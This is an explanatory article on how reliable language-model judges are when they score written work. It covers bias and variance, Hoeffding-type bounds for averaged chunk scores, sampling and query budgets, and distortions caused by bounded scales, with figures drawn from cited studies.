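# Reliability of language models as judges of written work: bias, variance and when averaged scores converge

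## How a language model scores a text, and what bias and variance mean

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to respond to whatever text it receives. Researchers call it a judge when it marks a piece of writing. Its scores cost much less than a human marker's, so it is easy to collect many of them. To score a long document, someone can cut it into consecutive parts, or chunks, have the judge score each one, and average the scores. How close that average comes to the score the document ought to get depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Averaging partly cancels mistakes that differ from one score to the next, but it does not reduce a mistake that recurs in every score.

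The practice began as a way to evaluate the output of other language models. It has since spread to training models and labelling data, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. For fiction, Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 newly published novels with readers' ratings and tested judges on 150 of them. For scholarly writing, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared judges with experts on scientific surveys and clinical systematic reviews. The assessment firm No More Marking has judges decide which of two pupils' essays is better. Ofqual, which regulates school qualifications in England, does not let exam boards use an AI system as the sole marker of a student's work, but it supports research on AI as a check on human marking,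 as Williamson explains in *Principles of AI use in marking*.

### From prompt to number

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) prints the complete prompt, or set of instructions, for a language model that judges news summaries. The prompt tells the model that it is a careful evaluator, names one dimension, such as coherence, and states the criterion for it. It sets a scale of whole numbers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), then supplies the article and the summary. The last instruction is to return only one number. An ordinary program then reads the model's reply and stores the first whole number between 1 and 5 as the score. Longer prompts contain a rubric, which lists several criteria and usually describes work at each level.

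Essay marking follows the same steps. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Each model received one prompt and one assignment per call, with no memory of any other assignment, and replied in a fixed format with a field for the mark. The scale nominally ran from 0 to 100, but the universities permit only certain marks. Between 60 and 69, for example, a model could give only 62, 65 or 68.

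A judge can also score a text with a checklist. In Zhu (2026), *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, the judge answered yes or no to whether a short science answer contained each of ten claims, and the score was the number of yeses. The program could not read the judge's reply for 30 of the 210 answers. All 30 belonged to three of the fifteen questions, and two of those questions had no scored answers left. An average over the remaining 180 therefore describes a somewhat different set of answers from the original 210. Averaging chunk scores carries the same risk when the unreadable replies come from one kind of chunk.

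Some judges score one text at a time, which researchers call pointwise scoring, while others compare two texts or rank a list. Averaging chunk scores requires pointwise scoring.

### Why long documents get cut up

Length is the obvious reason. The novels that Yang and Jin collected average 121,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the longest has 397,000, while most models of the time could take in 128,000. They add that models have trouble with very long inputs even below the limit. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports a severe case in which the judges' scores had a near-zero or negative correlation with human ratings of how well summaries covered government reports averaging 27,000 words. It recommends splitting such documents, among other remedies.

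A model can agree with experts more often on longer texts than on shorter ones, though. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the model GLM-5.1, working without a rubric, compared scientific surveys averaging about 29,000 tokens and agreed with experts 69% of the time on structure and 75% on content. On pairs of creative texts averaging 3,500 tokens, it agreed 59% of the time. The tasks differ in much besides length, so these figures cannot isolate its effect, but they suggest that the kind of judgement matters at least as much.

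Studies differ in what they show the judge besides the chunk. Yang and Jin gave it the chapter, some facts about the book and a plot summary of the earlier chapters, then averaged the chapter scores. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that writes research reports, shows the judge the full report and then repeats the section to be graded. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), the judge scores each chapter of a long story from 0 to 20 on sixteen criteria. Seven of these count faults, so lower scores are better, and those seven have to be reversed before averaging all sixteen.

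### True score, error, bias and variance

The true score of a text is the score it ought to get under a stated definition of quality. Write T for it and X for the score the judge gives. The error is X − T. If the same judge could score the same text a great many times, the errors would have an average, and that average is the bias, b. What remains in any single score after subtracting the true score and the bias is random error, e, which averages zero by construction. One score is therefore

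X = T + b + e.

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their own expected value, which here is T + b. That makes it the average of e², for which the usual symbol is σ²; its square root σ, the standard deviation, is in the units of the scale. To put a single number on how wrong a judge is, statisticians take the average of the squared error, the mean squared error. Writing E for "the expected value of", it splits in two:

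E[(X − T)²] = E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b·E[e] + E[e²] = b² + σ².

The middle term vanishes because e averages zero. Mean squared error is bias squared plus variance, with nothing left over.

The table compares two invented judges on a ten-point scale. The steady judge scores every text 0.8 points too high, with little variation. The erratic judge is right on average, but its typical score is off by more than a point. The last two columns give the mean squared error of an average of several scores whose random errors are independent. Averaging n such scores divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged.

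| Judge | Bias | Standard deviation | One score | Average of 4 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, too generous | +0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65 | 0.64 + 0.00 = 0.64 |
| Erratic, right on average | 0 | 1.2 | 0 + 1.44 = 1.44 | 0 + 0.36 = 0.36 | 0 + 0.09 = 0.09 |

The steady judge is the better choice if only one score will be collected, and the erratic judge is better with three or more. Averaging sixteen scores cuts the erratic judge's typical miss from 1.2 points to 0.3. It cuts the steady judge's only from 0.82 to 0.80, and no number of scores will bring it below 0.80. The same arithmetic applies to chunks of a document only under extra conditions, including one on how the quality of the parts relates to the quality of the whole.

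Whether a judge is unbiased depends on the population of texts over which its errors are averaged. Suppose a judge gives weak essays two points too many and strong essays two points too few. Its errors average zero over an even mix of the two, so it is unbiased over that mix, even though it is biased on every essay in it. The identity still holds over a collection of texts, but σ² must then be the variance of the errors rather than of the scores, because scores also vary with the quality of the texts.

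Zhu's test is useful because true scores are seldom available. Zhu built each answer from known claims and so knew exactly how many of the ten claims it contained. The judge marked 10.4% of the absent claims as present and 0.1% of the present claims as absent, and its totals were 0.46 too high on average. Those totals still had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so a high correlation cannot rule out this kind of bias.

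### Reliability and validity

Educational testing has two older terms for similar ideas, reliability and validity. Reliability is whether the same text gets the same score again, and validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Following work in political science, Chehbouni and colleagues connect random error with reliability and systematic error with validity.

A judge can score consistently without measuring what it is meant to measure. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who help run No More Marking and so have an interest in the method, give the extreme example of an AI that measures only the length of an essay. Its scores would be highly reproducible, but human markers look for something much broader. Milder versions occur in practice. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested gave nearly the same marks on rescoring, and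 their errors were largely systematic. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found seven judges steady when only the style of a text changed (0.945 on their measure of invariance) but much less responsive when its meaning changed (0.319).

Some statistics called reliability do not describe the judge. Zhu computed one such statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which rises when the items of a checklist tend to be met or missed together. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so it did not distinguish a judge that got almost one verdict in twenty wrong from a perfect one. When Zhu ran simulations that kept the judge's error rate fixed and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Readers can learn little about a judge from such a statistic unless they can compare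 it with the same statistic for the correct scores.

### Human marks as a reference

The true score of an essay or story can't be counted from a list of known claims, so researchers use a human mark, called a reference mark, instead. Human markers disagree considerably. Corsi and colleagues collect published figures for work comparable to their own. Correlations between first and second markers on a UK psychology degree ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units, and were lower for optional ones. For pairs of examiners who marked university exam answers without seeing each other's marks, correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

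Results from school exams are similar, on a much larger scale. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used about 16.4 million marking records from England's 2017 exams to estimate how often a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the grade based on senior examiners' marks. The probability was 0.96 for a mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Nearly all the grades that differed from the definitive one were a single grade away. Christodoulou and Wheadon put agreement between two people at about 85% on a simpler task, choosing the better of two pieces of creative writing.

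Academic reviewers are no more consistent. The organisers of the 2014 NeurIPS conference on machine learning sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted (cited in Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*).

Suppose two human markers each give the true score plus a random error, and the errors are independent with equal variance. The correlation between the markers is then the share of the variance in either one's marks that comes from the true scores. If that correlation is 0.47, the share is less than half, and a judge that always returned the true score would have a correlation with either marker of √0.47, or about 0.69. Corsi and colleagues treat the published figures as a ceiling as well as a benchmark. On this model the ceiling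 is the square root of those figures, which is higher but still well short of 1.

Human marks have a bias too, unless quality is defined as whatever these markers give. Over many texts, the random errors of the judge and the markers average out, and the mean gap between their scores settles at the judge's bias minus the markers' bias. If every marker in a department is two points too harsh, an unbiased judge will look two points too generous, and collecting more marks from the same department will only make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

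Random error in the reference marks can also make an accurate judge look biased when texts are sorted by those marks. Essays with very high marks are more likely than others to have been marked too generously. If the correlation between markers is 0.47 and marks are roughly normally distributed, essays marked 10 points above the mean deserve, on average, only 4.7 points above it. An error-free judge would therefore seem to under-mark them by 5.3 points. Corsi and colleagues had one moderated mark per assignment, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this kind of error from real disagreement.

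A gap between a model's scores and human marks is evidence of bias only relative to the quality those marks define. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a companion report to the study by Corsi and colleagues, accepts that an exam mark is an imperfect measure of true quality but uses it because universities recognise academic judgement as the standard. That is reasonable when the aim is to predict what a university would award. Williamson points out that a marking system might instead aim to improve on human marking, which would require different evidence of validity.

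Language model judges and human annotators are sometimes given different tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers use SummEval, a standard collection of news summaries with human scores. The human annotators had rated five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. Later studies had models score one summary at a time on other scales, and some defined "fluency" differently. Part of any gap between model and human scores in such a study comes from these differences in the task.

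A judge's measured bias can depend heavily on how the true score is defined, as Thailand's bar exam shows. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three trained examiners and 26 language-model judges mark the same fifteen answers out of 10, using the same official regulation and model answer. The examiners largely agreed on two of the three questions. On the third, some candidates reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. The regulation is supposed to define the true score, but it has no rule for that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points and the other gave 1 or 2. Most of the judges scored in or near the higher range, and none consistently matched the stricter examiner. A judge that gives one of these answers a 7 therefore has no bias by the majority's reading, but is at least five points too generous by the stricter examiner's.

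## The argument that averaged chunk scores converge

Averaging sixteen scores of one text gives a more precise estimate than any one score because they all estimate the same number. A document's chunk scores estimate a different number for each chunk, so inferring the document's quality from their average requires an argument with four premises.

Suppose a document has n chunks and a true score T. The chunks have true scores T₁ to Tₙ, the judge gives them scores X₁ to Xₙ, and X̄ is the average of the judge's scores.

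1. The document's true score is the mean of its chunks' true scores: T = (T₁ + … + Tₙ)/n.
2. Every score lies between a lowest value a and a highest value b.
3. The scores are independent: the error on one chunk carries no information about the error on another.
4. Each score is unbiased: the expected value of Xᵢ is Tᵢ.

It follows that, for any distance t greater than zero,

P(|X̄ − T| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

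P is probability and exp(x) is e to the power x. For any fixed t, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the average of enough chunk scores is almost certain to be close to the document's true score.

The argument assumes that the judge's errors on different chunks are independent. The true scores can still be similar, as when every chunk of a good report deserves an 8, because the argument treats them as fixed numbers. The assumption fails if, for example, the judge reads the chunks one after another in a single conversation and its first score influences the rest.

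The premise about the scale is the easiest to satisfy. *RoPoLL* (2026), which describes a way to combine the scores of several judges, points out that this premise doesn't have to be assumed separately, because the program that reads the judge's replies can only return values on the scale.

A document has a limited number of chunks, so the word "converge" can mislead. Cutting a 40-chunk report into 80 smaller chunks would give more scores, but the judge would score less text at a time, and its errors might be quite different. It is safer to read the inequality as a statement about a given number of chunks, or as a comparison between short and long documents.

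### Hoeffding's inequality and its proof

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the underlying result in 1963. In *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (reprinted 1994), Hoeffding limited the probability that a sum of independent random variables exceeds its expected value by a given amount, using only the range of each variable. For scores on a common scale, the two-sided version is

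P(|X̄ − E[X̄]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely the average score is to fall far from its expected value, E[X̄], and it requires only that the scores be bounded and independent. Unbiasedness makes E[X̄] equal to the mean of the chunks' true scores, and the premise about parts and wholes makes that mean equal to T. If either of these two assumptions fails, the inequality still holds, but the average may converge to the wrong number.

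The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a full proof. Let Dᵢ = Xᵢ − E[Xᵢ] be the random part of each score, and take any positive number λ. The average is too high by t or more exactly when D₁ + … + Dₙ ≥ nt, which is the same as exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) ≥ exp(λnt). By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity reaches a level c with a probability of at most its expected value divided by c. Hence

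P(X̄ − E[X̄] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λD₁) × … × exp(λDₙ)].

Here the proof uses independence. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so the expectation splits into n separate factors, E[exp(λD₁)] to E[exp(λDₙ)]. Next it uses the bounded scale. Hoeffding's lemma puts a ceiling of exp(λ²(b − a)²/8) on each factor. The lemma rests on the fact that a quantity confined to an interval of width b − a has a variance of at most (b − a)²/4, which it reaches when half the probability sits at each end. Multiplying the n ceilings gives

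P(X̄ − E[X̄] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt + nλ²(b − a)²/8).

This inequality holds for every positive λ, and its right-hand side is smallest when λ = 4t/(b − a)². The exponent is then −4nt²/(b − a)² + 2nt²/(b − a)² = −2nt²/(b − a)². Repeating the steps with the sign of every Dᵢ reversed gives the same bound for averages that are too low, and adding the two bounds produces the factor of 2.

The proof doesn't require the scores to have the same distribution. It bounds each factor separately, so some chunks can be much harder to score than others. The general theorem also allows each variable its own range, so it covers weighted averages, with n replaced by 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For example, if a report has 20 chunks of 1,500 words and 20 of 500, and the scores are weighted by length, the bound is the same as for 32 equally weighted chunks.

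The argument also requires the chunk scores to be independent. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* stresses that without independence, the expectation of a product does not generally split into a product of expectations, and the average may never converge to its expected value. In an extreme case, a judge scores the opening chunk and repeats that score for every other chunk, so its average over 40 chunks varies as much as a single score.

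### A report of 40 chunks

Take a report of 40 chunks and a judge that scores each from 1 to 10, so that b − a = 9. To find the margin for 95% confidence, set the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = (b − a) √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) = 9 × √(3.689/80) ≈ 1.93.

The average lies within 1.93 points of its expected value with a probability of at least 95%. That margin is too wide to be much help on a ten-point scale, since an average of 6 would be compatible with an expected value anywhere from about 4 to about 8. Solving for n gives n = (b − a)² ln(2/0.05)/(2t²), which comes to 150 chunks for a margin of ±1 and 598 for ±0.5.

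Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, use the same formula to decide how many prompts a test of a language model needs. For answers that are either right or wrong, it gives 185 prompts for a margin of 0.1 and 738 for 0.05. They apply it only to "simple properties", which someone can measure by scoring each response separately and averaging the scores. "Compound properties", such as whether accuracy declines as prompts get longer, exist only in the relation between several responses. In their terms, the first premise of the chunk argument is that a document's quality is a simple property of its chunks.

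The margin is much narrower if we know how variable the judge is. Suppose the random error of a chunk score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard deviation of the average of 40 scores, called its standard error, is then 1.2/√40 ≈ 0.19. By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent scores is approximately normal, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean about 95% of the time. This gives a margin of ±0.37. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends intervals of this kind for language model tests with many questions.

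Hoeffding's margin is 5.2 times as wide as the normal one, mainly because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the ends of the scale. It therefore has to cover the most erratic judge possible, one that gives 1s and 10s with equal probability. Such a judge has a standard deviation of 4.5, which is 3.75 times the 1.2 used in the normal margin. Real judges vary far less than their scales allow, as *RoPoLL* also observes. The remaining factor of about 1.4 arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution and every n, whereas the normal margin is an approximation that improves with n. Some of that factor is present because the inequality is looser than it needs to be. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) reports that nobody improved on Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand supplied factors that were missing from two of them.

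Bernstein's inequality lies between the two. Like Hoeffding's, it is a guarantee, but it uses the variance σ² as well as the range. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2015) gives an upper bound of exp(−nt²/(2σ² + ⅔(b − a)t)) on the probability that the average is too high by t or more. The table compares the three margins at 95% confidence for a scale of 1 to 10 and a standard deviation of 1.2.

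| Chunks | Hoeffding (range only) | Bernstein (range and variance) | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±3.87 | ±2.62 | ±0.74 |
| 40 | ±1.93 | ±0.86 | ±0.37 |
| 150 | ±1.00 | ±0.35 | ±0.19 |
| 600 | ±0.50 | ±0.15 | ±0.10 |

The figure of 1.2 has to be estimated, for instance by scoring the same chunks repeatedly. The spread of the 40 chunk scores is not a good substitute, because it also includes real differences in quality between the chunks.

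### What the average converges to when the judge is biased

Now drop the premise of unbiasedness. The letter b already stands for the top of the scale, so write βᵢ for the judge's bias on chunk i and β̄ for the mean of these biases over the document. The expected score of chunk i is Tᵢ + βᵢ, the expected average is T + β̄, and Hoeffding's inequality becomes

P(|X̄ − (T + β̄)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

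The average converges to the true score plus the mean bias. If the premise about parts and wholes fails too, the total error has a third component:

X̄ − T = (X̄ − E[X̄]) + β̄ + (mean of T₁, …, Tₙ − T).

Only the first bracket shrinks as n grows.

A confidence interval that ignores bias becomes less likely to contain the true score as more chunks are averaged. Let the mean bias be 0.8 and the standard deviation 1.2, as before. The normal 95% interval contains the true score about 73% of the time with 4 chunks, 44% with 10, and 1% with 40, because it narrows around a value that is 0.8 too high. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The usual 95% intervals covered the right value less often as the sample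 grew, because they left out the variation that comes from choosing one judge model and one prompt wording, a choice that affects every score in the sample.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) addresses a judge's systematic bias by rotating the scoring among several judges. But it uses the whole panel's average as its reference, so it cannot detect an error that all the judges share.

Bias matters less when the aim is to compare two documents. The difference between their average scores converges to the difference between their true scores plus the difference between their mean biases, so equal biases cancel, but unequal ones can reverse the result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system produces acceptable output 65% of the time, 2 percentage points more than the old version. The judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version's output,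 so the measured effect is a fall of 0.25 points, which a larger test would only estimate more precisely.

The fourth premise is stronger than the argument requires. The argument only needs β̄ to be zero, so errors on different chunks can cancel. If a judge scored narrative chunks one point too high and chunks full of figures one point too low, its average would still converge to the true score of a report with equal numbers of each. For a report with 30 narrative chunks and 10 chunks of figures, the average would converge to half a point above the true score.

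The errors have to cancel within every document whose score matters. If a judge adds 0.8 to every chunk of half the documents in a collection and subtracts 0.8 from every chunk of the other half, its score for any one document is wrong by about 0.8, however long the document is.

There are two correct descriptions of this judge. With the document held fixed, its chunk errors are independent but biased. With the document chosen at random from the collection, its errors have an expected value of zero but are correlated, because all the chunks of a document share an offset. The typical miss for a 40-chunk document is √(0.8² + 1.2²/40) ≈ 0.82 under either description. The argument for convergence needs errors that are both unbiased and independent under the same description, so someone who shows that a judge is unbiased over a collection of documents can't combine that result with independence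 within each document.

### Where the randomness comes from

A probability statement about X̄ makes sense only if X̄ is random. One source of this randomness is the judge. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program normally draws one at random, so scoring the same text again can give a different score. *TrustJudge* (2025) accordingly treats a score as a draw from a probability distribution over the points of the scale. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times, and these random draws accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the scores.

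With this kind of randomness, independence is very plausible if every chunk goes to the judge in a separate call, because each call samples separately. Unbiasedness is a demanding premise, because E[Xᵢ] is now the judge's long-run average score for chunk i, and that average must equal the score the chunk ought to get.

Removing a judge's randomness does not necessarily remove its errors. *TrustJudge* computes the expected value of the score from the model's probabilities, which leaves the long-run average unchanged. A more common method is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draws favour likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Suppose a judge gives a chunk a 6 with probability 0.4 and a 7 with probability 0.6, and the chunk deserves 6.6. Repeated draws would average 6.6, but at temperature zero the judge returns a 7 every time,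 a fixed error of +0.4 that repeat scoring cannot average out.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, partly because doing so can change the expected score. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across questions from one third to one. Its expected score rises from 2/3 at the ordinary temperature to 3/4 at temperature zero.

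Randomness can also come from choosing which chunks to score. But if a deterministic judge scores all 40 chunks, rerunning it gives the same scores, and their average differs from the true score by a fixed amount. Probability then applies only if we treat the errors as random draws from a population, such as all the errors this judge makes on text of this kind.

Miller does something similar with test questions, treating them as a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population" in order to estimate a model's underlying skill rather than just its results on those questions. Random sampling is harder to assume for chunks of one document. Its author wrote them in sequence, on one subject and in one style, and nothing in the scoring procedure makes the judge's errors on them independent. Even for test questions, Miller found standard errors up to three times as large after accounting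 for groups of related questions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If one deterministic model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the gap is exact for those 100 questions. It is weak evidence about other questions of the same type, because the number right would typically vary by about 5 from one set of questions to another. Wang adds that only prediction noise matters to someone who cares about one specific set of questions. A document scored in full is such a set. With a deterministic judge, the average of its 40 scores is exactly what that judge gives the document, but it is an uncertain estimate of what the judge would give the author's next report.

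### Scoring a random sample of chunks

Scoring only a random sample of the chunks introduces randomness that does not depend on the judge or on an imagined population. Suppose the document has N chunks and the sample contains n different ones. The sampled scores aren't independent, because drawing a chunk with an above-average score lowers the average of those left. Hoeffding proved in the 1963 paper that the original bound still applies despite this dependence. If the first scores drawn are too high, the lower scores left tend to bring the sample average back down. When n reaches N, the sample average equals the average over the whole document.

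The standard error takes this into account. If S is the standard deviation of the N chunk scores and the judge is deterministic, it is

(S/√n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

The second factor is the finite-population correction. For a document of 40 chunks with S = 1.5, a sample of 10 has a 95% margin of ±0.82, compared with ±0.93 without the correction. For a sample of 20 the margin is ±0.47 instead of ±0.66, and for all 40 it is zero.

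Serfling showed in 1974 that Hoeffding's inequality allows a similar correction, which replaces n in the exponent with the larger number n/(1 − (n − 1)/N). For 20 chunks out of 40 on a scale of 1 to 10, this narrows the margin from ±2.73 to ±1.98. Bardenet and Maillard sharpened the result for samples of more than half the population, so that this margin also falls to zero when n = N.

All these margins are relative to the average the judge would give the complete document. Scoring every chunk reduces the margin to zero but leaves the mean bias β̄ unchanged.

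If the judge's scores are random as well, the two variances add up. With S now standing for the spread of the expected chunk scores and σ² for the average variance of the judge's draws, the variance of the sample average is

(S²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1) + σ²/n.

Scoring each sampled chunk k times divides the last term by k and leaves the other unchanged. Take S = 1.5, σ = 1.2 and a budget of 40 calls to the judge. Scoring each of the 40 chunks once gives a standard error of 0.19, while scoring 10 random chunks four times each gives 0.46, so it is better to score every chunk once before repeating any. Miller's calculations for test questions show the same limit on repetition. In his example of right-or-wrong questions with evenly spread difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

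### Dividing a budget of repeated queries

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, study how to score K answers with a total of B queries to the judge. Each query about answer i returns its true score sᵢ plus a random error with mean zero and variance of at most σᵢ². They want to make the largest error among the K average scores as small as possible.

When the variances are known, their method sends each new query to the answer with the largest σᵢ²/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of queries already spent on it. That ratio is the variance of the answer's average so far. Always reducing the largest one keeps them roughly level, and each answer ends up with a share of the budget proportional to its variance. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the largest error is then no more than

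√((2(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/B) × ln(2K/δ)).

The proof applies a bound similar to Hoeffding's to each average and adds up the K probabilities of failure. The variances are unknown in practice, so a second version of the method first estimates them by querying every answer a fixed number of times. It then uses deliberately high estimates so that an answer still gets more queries after a few similar scores in a row.

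To test this, Saha and colleagues took 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a public collection with human ratings, and had two small models rate each answer 30 times from 0 to 4. Each simulated query drew one of an answer's 30 stored ratings at random. For helpfulness as rated by GPT-4.1 nano, dividing 50,000 queries equally among the answers gave a largest error of 0.41, and their method reduced it to 0.27. Equal division needed 100,000 queries to reach 0.29, so their method needed about half as many queries for similar accuracy.

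The method could also be applied to the K chunks of a document, and it would suit someone who wants a dependable score for each chunk. It has no advantage for the document's average, because dividing the B queries equally and dividing them in proportion to the variance give that average the same variance, (σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/(KB). Dividing them in proportion to the standard deviation gives a lower variance. With 400 queries for 20 chunks whose standard deviation is 0.5 and 20 whose standard deviation is 2, it reduces the standard error from 0.073 to 0.063.

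If the zero-mean assumption fails and the errors on answer i have mean βᵢ, the judge's scores vary around sᵢ + βᵢ instead of the true score sᵢ. Repeated queries cannot distinguish this from an unbiased judge scoring an answer whose true score is sᵢ + βᵢ. The theorems still bound the distance from each average to the judge's long-run average, but the distance to the true score can be larger by up to |βᵢ|.

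The experiment has the same limit. The budgets came to 50 or 100 draws per answer from a store of 30 ratings, so the averages could only approach the mean of the stored ratings. Saha and colleagues also report that correlations with human ratings rose as the budget grew. Reducing random error should raise these correlations even if the judge has a constant bias, because a constant bias doesn't affect correlation. If a judge gives an answer the same wrong score every time, the variance for that answer is zero, so the method makes almost no further queries about it after the initial round. This is sensible because more queries would return the same score, but detecting the error requires a reference mark from outside the judge.

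## Bounded scores: what a fixed scale guarantees and what it distorts

Keeping scores within bounds takes little effort, but the program that reads the judge's replies must enforce the limits. *RoPoLL* lists, among other failures, faulty programs that store numbers far outside the scale. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, replaced such numbers with the nearest end of the scale, so a reply of "85" on a ten-point scale would become 10. If the judge was marking out of 100, the score should have been 8.5, so the stored score is within bounds but 1.5 points too high.

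### Refusals and unreadable replies

Sometimes a judge refuses to score a text, or the program collecting the scores cannot read its reply. Some programs then record a fixed fallback score such as 0. *RoPoLL* reports average failure rates across 13 judges of 0.59% on HelpSteer2 and 3.38% on its successor, HelpSteer3. The smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual prompts in HelpSteer3.

Suppose a judge's reply is unreadable with probability α, and unreadable replies are given a fallback score f. If the judge is otherwise unbiased, the expected score for a chunk that deserves T is (1 − α)T + αf, so the bias is α(f − T). On a scale of 0 to 10 with a fallback of 0, better chunks lose more points. A chunk that deserves a 7 scores 0.24 points too low on average at a failure rate of 3.38%, and 2.3 points too low at 33%.

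Dropping the unreadable replies avoids this bias but can introduce another. Suppose a novel has 32 chunks that deserve an 8 and 8 violent ones that deserve a 3, so its true average is 7. If a judge refuses to mark half of the violent chunks and scores everything else correctly, the remaining 36 scores average 7.44. The four scores are not missing at random, because the chunks without scores differ in quality from the rest. The overall failure rate doesn't show this, so someone has to check which chunks failed, as Zhu did with the unreadable checklist replies.

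The fixed scale does limit how far the missing scores can move the average. Each must lie between 1 and 10, so the complete average is between 6.8 (if all four are 1s) and 7.7 (if all four are 10s). In general, if m of n scores are missing, the interval has width (b − a)m/n, where a and b are the ends of the scale. The interval holds regardless of why the scores are missing.

### Forced bias at the top and bottom

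Suppose a chunk deserves 10 out of 10, and the judge gives it a 10 four times out of five and a 9 otherwise. The expected score is 9.8, and the scale has no score above 10 that could offset the 9s. Any judge whose scores for a perfect chunk vary at all is therefore biased on that chunk.

The smallest possible bias depends on how much the scores vary. Let D = b − X be the shortfall from the top score, d its expected value and R = b − a the width of the scale. Since D lies between 0 and R, D² can never exceed R × D, and so E[D²] ≤ Rd. But E[D²] is also the variance plus the squared mean, σ² + d². Hence σ² + d² ≤ Rd, and solving for d gives

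d ≥ (R − √(R² − 4σ²))/2.

When σ is small compared with R, this is about σ²/R. On a scale of 1 to 10 with a standard deviation of 1.2, the smallest possible bias is 0.16 points. A judge could have a bias that small only by giving a perfect chunk a 10 about 98% of the time and a 1 otherwise. Real mistakes are likely to be smaller and more frequent, which makes the bias larger. If the judge never gives a perfect chunk less than some score c, then R in the formula becomes 10 − c.

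| Lowest score the judge gives a perfect chunk | Smallest bias, standard deviation 0.5 | Smallest bias, standard deviation 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.31 |
| 7 | −0.09 | −0.60 |

The bias is the same size at the bottom of the scale but in the opposite direction, so a chunk that deserves a 1 scores too high. Chunks close to either end have the same problem. If a judge's scores for a chunk all lie between 7 and 10 and have a standard deviation of 1.2, their expected value cannot exceed 9.4, so the judge is biased on any such chunk that deserves more than that. The average over a document of 40 perfect chunks would converge to 9.4 at best. This bias toward the middle is one possible source of the compression that researchers find in essay marking. Chunks of middling quality aren't forced to have this bias, so a scale whose top level is well above the best text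 expected largely avoids it.

### Favoured numbers and narrow ranges

Judges can also distort the middle of the scale by overusing certain numbers. Sato and colleagues had four models rate translations from 0 to 9, testing each model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. After this training, scores often bunched around 8, even though the distribution of human scores varied by language pair. The more sharply a model's scores bunched, the less they tended to agree with human scores (a correlation of −0.60). Even so, the instruction-trained version agreed with human scores better than the earlier version in 24 of 28 comparisons. These models were small and are now old, so current judges may bunch their scores to a different degree.

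Bunching also makes averages look reliable, because a judge that gives almost every chunk an 8 produces a narrow confidence interval around 8 whether the document is good or bad.

A narrow range of scores is hard to interpret. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5 to score 246 articles from three leading information systems journals, based on their introductions and conclusions. The scores ran from 6.0 to 9.6 on a scale of 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 0.50. All the articles had passed demanding peer review, so the narrow range may be partly correct.

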